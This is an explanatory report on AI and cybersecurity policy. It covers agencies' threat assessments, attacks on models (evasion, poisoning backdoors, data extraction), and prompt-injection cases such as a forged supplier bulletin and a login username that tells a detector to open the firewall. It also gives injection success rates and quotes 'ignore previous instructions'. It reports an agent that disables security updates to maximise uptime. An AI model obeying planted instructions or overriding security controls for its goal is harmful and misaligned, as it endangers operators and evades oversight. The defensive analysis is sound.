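# Cybersecurity of AI systems and AI in cyber defence: national strategies and policy questions

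## Securing AI, defending with AI, and defending against AI

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. Companies and governments run artificial intelligence (AI) systems that need protection like any other software, and they also use AI to protect their other systems. Criminals and hostile states use AI as well. Much of the responsibility for dealing with these developments falls to national cyber agencies, which advise on computer security and in some countries enforce it, and to the firms that operate power stations, factories and water supplies.

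Public debate tends to file all of this under "AI and cybersecurity". That label covers three problems, which have different victims and different remedies.

AI system security means protecting AI systems from attackers who tamper with a model, its training data or the software around it, or who feed the model text that makes it misbehave. It concerns anyone who builds or uses AI. AI-enabled defence means using AI to find flaws in software, spot intruders, respond to them and repair the damage. The main doubts are whether the tools work and how much freedom to give them. A third issue is attacks that use AI, whose targets may contain no AI. A hospital running fifteen-year-old software has to worry about an attacker with a good AI model even if the hospital has never bought an AI product.

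The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical guidance many American organisations follow, makes the same distinctions. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft released for comment in December 2025, call the three areas Secure, Defend and Thwart. A NIST slide describes them as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI. The draft is not final, and NIST says on the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, that it is still reviewing comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses there in place of "artificial intelligence".

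*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, uses nearly the same split in trying to measure how well prepared countries are. Its headings are threat, adoption and defence, and it draws on consultations with more than 200 experts. It treats AI-generated disinformation as a broader risk outside the core of cybersecurity, because that core concerns whether data and systems stay confidential, intact and available.

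### Some basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. Users are at risk from when an attacker learns of the vulnerability until they install the patch, which may be long after the maker released it. A vulnerability that attackers know about before the maker has a patch is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

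Attackers often don't need zero-days. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies warned of a campaign against a family of Siemens industrial controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were scanning for controllers reachable from the internet. They had AI-written exploit scripts disguised as monitoring tools, and were also using publicly known vulnerabilities.

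Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. A person who steals or downloads them can run the model on their own machines, where its maker can neither monitor them nor cut them off. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent's usual parts: a language model, the tools and outside data it can reach, a memory, and a planning procedure. The tools matter most for security because an agent that goes wrong can use them to delete a file or approve a payment, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

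Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. Much of it depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. Unlike office computers, these are hard to switch off for an update, and unexpected network traffic can disrupt them.

### One water utility, three problems

A hypothetical utility supplies a mid-sized city. Industrial controllers run its pumps and valves, and their network connects to the office network at a few points. The utility has a small security team and has recently bought two AI products.

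The first product is a maintenance assistant. Engineers ask it why a pump is vibrating, and it searches manuals, sensor histories, old work orders and supplier emails. It can also open new work orders and order parts. An attacker can misuse it without breaking into anything, using a technique called prompt injection. He can send the utility a service bulletin, in the style of a real supplier, with a line of text telling any AI system that reads it to forward the site's network diagrams to an outside address. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A more patient attacker could use data poisoning, altering the sensor histories used for training so that the assistant learns to treat a failing bearing as normal.

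The assistant's connections add to the danger. The Australian centre and its partners describe an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Nothing in the logs looks suspicious, because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", and the water utility's assistant, which can spend money on parts, is vulnerable to it.

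Some failures can occur without an attacker. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts. Maximising uptime would be a natural goal for a water utility.

The second product is an intrusion detector. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it, such as an office laptop suddenly sending commands to a pump. Megas and colleagues write that AI can sift through large volumes of alerts, separate real threats from noise, suggest what to do during an attack, and lock systems down automatically. This help is attractive to a team of three people covering nights and weekends, but automatic lockdowns can do harm when the detector is wrong. Isolating an office laptop by mistake loses someone an hour's work, while isolating a controller may leave operators unable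 to monitor a pumping station.

Finally, the attacker in the example also has an AI agent, and this has already happened. In January 2026 an unknown intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and reconstructed the intrusion in *AI in the Breach*. The intruder used commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. When the intruder asked Claude to survey the internal network, it found a server that linked the office side to the industrial side and marked it as an important target. Nothing Dragos recovered suggests that the intruder had been looking for industrial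 systems or knew much about them. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk on the server's login page, which asked for a single password.

None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems.

Dragos concludes from the case that the AI contributed speed and background knowledge but no new technique. It found the industrial gateway within hours, while a person surveying by hand would usually need considerably longer. This fits the test results in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), where three of ten unnamed models produced workable plans for attacks on industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Dragos also concludes that firewalls and good passwords are no longer enough, and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks for intruders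 as well. That may well be right, but Dragos sells such monitoring, and the attempt at Monterrey failed at a password prompt, so the case is better evidence for doing basic security properly than for any particular product.

### How a remedy for one problem can feed another

Suppose the utility accepts the advice to monitor and wants its detector to keep up with an attacker who moves in hours. The obvious step is to let the detector act without waiting for a person, so the security team gives it an account that can read every log, block any address, disable any user and change the firewall.

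That account is now among the most valuable things on the network. If the detector uses a language model to interpret what it sees, an attacker can also give it instructions. SecureWorld's *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the room or team that watches for intrusions) describes how attackers plant instructions in log entries, emails or support tickets that staff ask the AI to summarise. In the utility's case, an attacker might try to log in with a username containing an instruction to treat his address as trusted. The login fails, but the system records the username. If the detector reads the record and follows the instruction, its own permissions let it open the firewall. This would not work on a purely statistical detector, which does not follow written instructions, but an attacker who increases his traffic slowly enough may cause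 it to classify his presence as normal.

Patching has the same difficulty. Defenders need to patch quickly because attackers move fast, and an agent that installs patches across hundreds of machines would help. The agencies' agent guidance gives a hypothetical example in which such an agent has permission to write to any part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the evidence of what the insider did earlier.

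Even the maintenance assistant's library creates a security risk. To make the assistant useful, the utility gathers its manuals, network diagrams and equipment lists into one searchable store. An intruder who reaches that store finds in one place the material that Claude had to piece together at Monterrey.

The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each system only the access its task requires. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out an agent that disconnects machines at a waterworks. Megas and colleagues, however, count automated lock-down among the opportunities of AI-enabled defence, and ask for human checks and for confidence thresholds that show when an output is reliable enough to act on. The two positions are hard to fully reconcile. Requiring a person to approve each action protects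 the utility if the detector is deceived, but it also slows the response to a fast attacker. A sensible compromise would let the detector isolate office computers on its own, where an error does little harm and is easy to reverse, but require it to alert a person before it acts on a controller. It would also let the detector tighten rules but not loosen them, so the false username above would achieve nothing. An attacker could still try to trick it into blocking legitimate users, though that would be a smaller problem.

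The three problems also share remedies. Megas and colleagues write that "each Focus Area enables the other two", since a well-secured detector is better at catching attackers, and knowledge of how attackers use AI helps in securing it. For example, a firm barrier between the office and industrial networks hinders an intruder like the one at Monterrey. It also limits the damage if an attacker uses a false service bulletin to take over the maintenance assistant, because the assistant cannot send commands to the pumps. For this reason, the Australian centre and its partners want organisations to handle AI within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline. Difficulties arise with measures that add a new AI system or widen the powers of an existing one.

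### What a national cyber agency can do

The utility's managers will probably turn to their national cyber agency for help, and what they get depends on the country. Some agencies only advise, some are regulators that can inspect and penalise companies, and some belong to an intelligence service. Several combine these roles.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps them through serious incidents but does not regulate them. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body within the Department of Homeland Security, can order federal civilian agencies to fix their systems but mainly advises the companies and local utilities that run critical infrastructure. The NSA, an intelligence service within the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and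 helps secure military and classified systems. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), under the interior ministry, advises the public and supervises companies that have legal security duties. France's ANSSI, which reports to the prime minister's office and is separate from the intelligence services, gives advice and oversees compliance with the security rules for operators of vital services.

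Each arrangement has a drawback. An intelligence service sees threats that nobody else does, but it may want to keep a vulnerability secret so it can use it, even when a patch would make the public safer. Companies may hesitate to report a break-in to a regulator that can fine them for it. An adviser avoids both problems but can't make anyone follow its advice.

American water utilities illustrate that last limit. After attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026, CISA published guidance and urged operators to reduce their exposure, but it could not require these steps (Kovacs, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water, tried during the Biden administration to make basic cybersecurity measures compulsory for water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, 2026).

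## How national agencies judge the threat from AI-assisted attacks

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies warned business leaders that AI was about to transform hacking, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Their agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the signatories included the chiefs of the NCSC and of the NSA's cyber directorate. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) runs to three pages, and its case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

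1. AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
2. This ability spreads quickly, so less skilled attackers soon have it too.
3. Most organisations install patches too slowly to keep up.
4. Leaders must therefore act now.

The agencies' use of "months" is vague because they did not say which models would be able to do what, or by when. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, a news report on the statement, took them to mean that models with advanced hacking skills would be publicly available within the year. CyberScoop also noted that the agencies cite no classified evidence. Five of the six signatories work for signals intelligence services and may well know more than they publish, but outsiders can't check that. Agencies also have a reason to err towards alarm, since a missed disaster would hurt their credibility much more than an early warning would, so their premises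 need support from public evidence.

### From flaw to attack

In May 2025 the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shrink it further. When a software maker publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw, and attack everyone who has not yet updated. This takes skill and patience, and AI reduces the need for both. Neither the 2025 forecast nor the June statement contains measurements that would separate AI's contribution from the existing trend.

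Officials do have numbers for the discovery of flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026. He said large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports these figures in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* and adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Six weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had described the same gap between record patching and attacks in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

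That gap counts against the agencies' argument but does not refute it. Software makers found many of these flaws themselves, and finding a flaw before attackers do is a success for defence. But every patch also shows attackers where to look. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned earlier in the year of a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovered old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. A company that can't install those updates fast enough may be less safe than if nobody had found the flaws.

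The agencies have better evidence for a claim slightly different from the first premise, that AI shortens the time a mistake can go undiscovered. On 24 November the NCSC wrote that attackers using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The difference affects the remedy, because software makers don't issue patches for passwords that employees leave in public files.

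### How fast the ability spreads

The claim about the spread of AI capabilities has the most support. CyberScoop reports that open models are about six to eight months behind those of the largest AI companies. It also reports that older commercial models and open Chinese models could already do what had alarmed the US government about Anthropic's Fable 5.

The open-source tool Artex shows how quickly attack software can spread. It is a framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. It uses AI to automate the work, from the first survey of a network to the theft of data. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's warnings, Artex came out in July 2026 and the FBI dates its malicious use to at least August. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. A search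 of web-crawl data from June to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the count measures interest in the tool and not the number of attacks, but it suggests that taking the code down did little to stop the tool from spreading.

Attackers also need a model to run such a framework. The NCSC says they use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. Restricting the most capable models would therefore do little to stop these attackers, who can make do with less capable ones.

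So far, the evidence is mostly that ordinary attacks are becoming easier to carry out. The NCSC found that the tools these AI agents use gave attackers nothing they could not already get. It is less clear how soon the ability to break into a well-defended network will spread in the same way.

### Who patches too slowly

The NCSC reported in its annual review that even hackers with links to foreign states often get in through flaws that the victim could have patched. Horne had made a similar complaint in June, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes him as seeing "far too many significant incidents" that were possible because the fundamentals were missing. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, told Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, that attackers still exploit basic security failures,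 even in cases that involve AI.

All of this evidence comes from people who investigate break-ins. They mostly see organisations that were attacked, which are likely to be worse at patching than the rest, so their experience can't establish that *most* organisations patch too slowly. But the agencies don't need to show that. If an attacker can easily scan every address on the internet, a slow minority provides enough targets, and when that minority includes hospitals and waterworks, the harm reaches people who patch their own computers promptly.

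Another FBI official, Colleen Ferranti, told a conference on 8 September 2026, the day before the bureau published a new cyber strategy, that quarterly patching was no longer enough. She wanted organisations to patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks. Continuous patching is harder for a waterworks than for an office, and the Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles as a particular danger. Their list of actions allows for this by putting patching second, after cutting unnecessary internet connections and isolating systems that don't need to be connected.

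### Checking the 2025 forecast

The NCSC's May 2025 forecast has proved fairly accurate. The agency expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack, and by November 2026 it was reporting that this had happened. It also expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on AI models and commercial testing tools and rent the result to novices. Misuse of testing tools did become the main story of autumn 2026, but the best-known tool was free, so nobody needed to rent it.

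The NCSC's boldest judgement was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of roughly 25 to 35% on the British government's standard scale. It added that skilled people would have to stay involved. The judgement about automation still holds in a narrow sense. The FBI now describes attacks as largely automated, but people choose the targets and supervise the runs, and most of the attacks are not advanced. The claim about skilled people looks weaker after the Monterrey intrusion, where the AI supplied industrial knowledge that the intruder seems to have lacked.

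In November 2026 the agency published a new assessment that looks ahead to 2028. According to the headline of its press release, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The more exact judgement, quoted by Martin, is that criminals or states are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The forecast could come true without a power cut, for example if malware that used AI disabled some of an infrastructure company's office computers for a week. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, and considers China the best equipped to attack British infrastructure with it, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within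 two years* (2026).

### What the agencies saw in the autumn

Three weeks after the annual review, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no number or baseline. Its evidence included incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the incidents involved automated attempts, in quick succession, on an organisation's internet-facing systems. Some caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold. The agency named Artex and five similar frameworks, which suggests that somebody had identified the software in at least some of the cases. One reported victim of Artex is the European Commission, which suffered a breach in October.

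A rise in reports can mean that attacks have increased or that victims have learned what to look for, and by November the agencies had been talking about AI for months. A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't have to mean a rise in attacks overall, because criminals who would have broken in by hand last year may have switched to AI. This may partly explain why the NCSC reported a marked rise at the end of a month that had begun with experts seeing no surge in exploitation.

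The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning dated 5 December, gives more detail on how investigators recognise AI. It describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, and draws on reports to the bureau and its own investigations. Some clues come close to identifying the tool. Artex may put its own name in the files it creates, or in the label that a program sends to identify itself to a website, although the FBI points out that attackers can change the labels. Other clues are behavioural: quick decisions, rapid changes to a request that has just failed, and immediate use of newly found passwords. These support an inference that an AI agent is at work, but because an ordinary script is also fast, only the ability to adapt distinguishes the agent.

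The FBI, too, gave no count of incidents. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no victims or culprits. In the same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Officials attributed most of the wave of technology outages in November to technical faults, so the outages are not part of this evidence.

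British and American agencies describe the same tools in use over the same months, and CISA and the NCSC both refer to actual incidents. AI-assisted attacks have therefore probably increased. The size of the increase is unknown, as is the share of the damage that would have happened without AI.

### Why the advice still starts with the basics

The Five Eyes agencies expect a transformation within months, but they say of their recommendations that "these actions are not new". Besides disconnecting and patching, they tell leaders to replace unsupported systems, control who can log in to what, and rehearse for a break-in. Bilnoski went further and said that the measures that would have prevented yesterday's attacks will prevent those of the next 18 months.

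The main reason is the agencies' casework. None of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks was new, and the NCSC says that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. AI models seem to most often exploit the same weaknesses when nobody directs them to a particular one. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. The new frameworks are also noisy because they try everything, so an organisation that monitors its network has a good chance of detecting them, though the NCSC cautions that later versions may be stealthier.

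Basic measures are also useful even if the forecasts are wrong. A utility that closes an unneeded connection is safer whether or not the next intruder uses AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks the alternative of fighting AI with AI is not ready. He argues that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works and little is lost when it fails, while a defender's tool acts on live systems and can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. He expects attackers to gain more from AI for now. According to the annual review, the long-run outlook is more hopeful because defenders own their networks and can change them, but that advantage depends on investment.

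A laboratory result from December somewhat weakens this reasoning. Two AI models solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the network contained no deliberately planted flaw. One model broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The testers had hardened the network, so the usual complaint about neglected basic security does not explain the result. If open models stay six to eight months behind the leading ones, attackers could have comparable models by the summer of 2027.

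The NCSC responded on 1 December by telling organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. These measures are familiar, but the deadline is much shorter, and many organisations will find it hard to meet. To patch within hours, a firm that now patches every quarter needs people on call, a way to test updates quickly, and managers who accept that an urgent patch sometimes breaks something.

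## How AI systems can be attacked

Programmers can patch ordinary software because it consists of written instructions. If a login page accepts an empty password, they can find the lines responsible, change them and check that the page now refuses it. An AI model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs fit the examples. Programmers cannot remove a bad behaviour by deleting a line, because it comes from the same weights that produce the good behaviour.

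A developer who finds that a model follows instructions in malicious emails can train it on more examples, add a warning to its instructions or put a filter in front of it, and test again. If the model failed on 200 of 1,000 test emails before the fix and on 2 afterwards, it has improved, but the test covers a tiny share of the emails an attacker could write.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that cryptographers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore can't rule out a successful attack. The result doesn't establish how long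 an attacker would need to find that prompt, so only testing can show how hard today's models are to attack. A defence is still useful if it makes the search take more effort than the attack is worth.

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The water utility's intrusion detector could be either kind, while its maintenance assistant is generative. Within each kind, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's inner workings, while a "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its users should assume that attackers have studied its inner workings.

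### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input slightly so that a finished model misreads it. Let f be a classifier and x an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. One common measure of size is the biggest change to any single pixel, so a person would not notice the change if ε is small. A targeted attack requires f(x + δ) to be a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign.

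Tiny changes to an image can affect a classifier's output because their effects add up across many pixels. A very simple classifier might multiply each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, add up the results, and choose a label according to whether the total is above zero. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With 100,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it falls by 10, though no pixel has changed by more than 0.01. Modern networks are far more complicated, but tiny changes can add up in them in a similar way.

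An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to fool the model. An attacker without the weights can query the model repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Another option is to build a substitute model and attack that, since an input that fools one model often fools another.

Real attackers often use cruder methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating what to change. To evade the utility's detector, an intruder must also keep the altered network traffic valid and make sure it still serves the intruder's purpose. This makes evasion harder than with images, but researchers have evaded both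 malware and intrusion detectors.

The best-established defence is adversarial training, which chooses the weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct label and L measures the error. The inner step finds the most damaging permitted change to each training example, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model copes with it. This is expensive and usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It can provide an actual proof that no change below a certain size will alter the result. But the proof covers only small changes, and cropping or blurring an image can easily exceed the limit.

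Many other defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe one project that bypassed 10 methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 published defences. These defences had looked strong because their inventors tested them against weak or familiar attacks.

### Data poisoning

Poisoning happens during training. An attacker who can alter the training data may try to make the model worse overall, or wrong about a few chosen cases. The attacker may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

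Vassilev and colleagues note that operators of industrial systems often retrain their attack detectors on fresh data, because a plant's normal signals drift over time. An intruder who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to accept them, so the intruder's later attack raises no alarm.

Large language models learn from text gathered from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Bigger models train on more text, so under this assumption they should be harder to poison.

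Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption and found it wrong. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, into each training set. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

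The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

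Another experiment used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In that case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

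These results make poisoning look much more practical, but they don't demonstrate an attack on a commercial product. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an agent leak files under particular conditions might need many more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and extra training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. An attacker would also have to get poisoned documents past the developer's filters. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, about 90 times as much as that model. The study doesn't show that 250 documents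 would be enough to poison a model this large, but developers can no longer count on the volume of training data to dilute poisoned documents.

Filtering the training data helps most when poisoned data makes up a fairly large share of it, but Souly and colleagues describe a case where the share is small. An attacker can also tamper with a finished model before a buyer downloads it, without touching the training data.

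### Extracting private data

Models memorise some of their training data. Researchers first showed this in language models by planting made-up, easily recognised sequences in the data and getting the models to repeat them. Later work recovered real email addresses, phone numbers and passages of newspaper articles. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models have revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. Larger models tend to memorise more. An attacker who has part of a record is more likely to get the rest, because a model can often continue a text from its training data when given the opening words.

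Membership inference attacks try only to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, but even this can be damaging if the data came from patients at an HIV clinic. Other attacks target the model itself, using large numbers of queries to work out its design or copy its abilities.

For the water utility, the documents its assistant looks up are a more immediate worry than its training data. When an engineer asks a question, the software finds relevant manuals and emails and places them in the prompt. If those include a network diagram, a user who was never meant to see it may get its contents by asking. The developer's instructions can leak in the same way. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers used a small set of fixed questions to recover more than 60% of such hidden prompts for some combinations of model and data.

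One protection against memorisation is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. It offers a mathematical guarantee but can reduce accuracy. It also does not protect documents that the software adds to the prompt later, so the software has to check which documents each user may see before fetching them.

### Prompt injection

The false service bulletin sent to the water utility was an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hid instructions in material the system would read. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to get a chatbot to break its rules. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who may never see the hidden instructions.

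Both forms work because the model receives everything as one stream of text. Developers insert special markers to separate their own instructions, the user's request and outside material, and they train models to give some of these more weight than others. But the markers are part of the same stream, and an attacker can write text that imitates them. Training gives the model a strong tendency to follow these priorities, but the software does not enforce them.

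Many security engineers see a resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection, an attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to store or look up, even if it contains SQL.

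*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the NCSC published in December 2025, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Databases handle commands and data differently by design, so engineers can enforce the separation, but language models have no such separation to enforce. Someone who misses this difference might buy a filter that blocks phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and assume the problem is solved, although an attacker can reword the request in endless ways.

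In the NCSC post, David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The confused deputy in the procurement example was a trusted program that misused its powers on behalf of an outsider. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C argues that they can't fix a language model, so they should limit the damage it can do and not use one at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. This advice seems right for current models, though his argument leaves room for a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

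The possible damage grows with an agent's permissions. Without any tools, the utility's assistant could at worst give an engineer a misleading summary. David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can. Vassilev and colleagues add that an email containing injected instructions could make an assistant forward the email to everyone in the address book, spreading it like a worm.

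### How often injections succeed

Attack success rates measured in 2026 range from zero to more than 40%, largely because the tests give the attacker very different amounts of freedom. In an easy version, Reflection AI planted one fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user, in material that 11 open-weight models read during office-style tasks. It then repeated the test with a short policy in the developer's instructions telling the model to treat such material as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models on two sets of tasks.

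| Model | Set 1, no policy | Set 1, with policy | Set 2, no policy | Set 2, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A few sentences of instruction made a large difference with almost no downside, so there is little reason to leave them out. However, a model that resisted all 949 attacks in the first set could still have a true attack success rate of about 0.3%. More importantly, the attacker never changed his message, and Reflection AI states that the results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

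*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants, who could adapt their attacks, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Every model failed at least some of the time, and attacks succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), both 2025 models. Resistance was only weakly related to scores on a test of scientific reasoning, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

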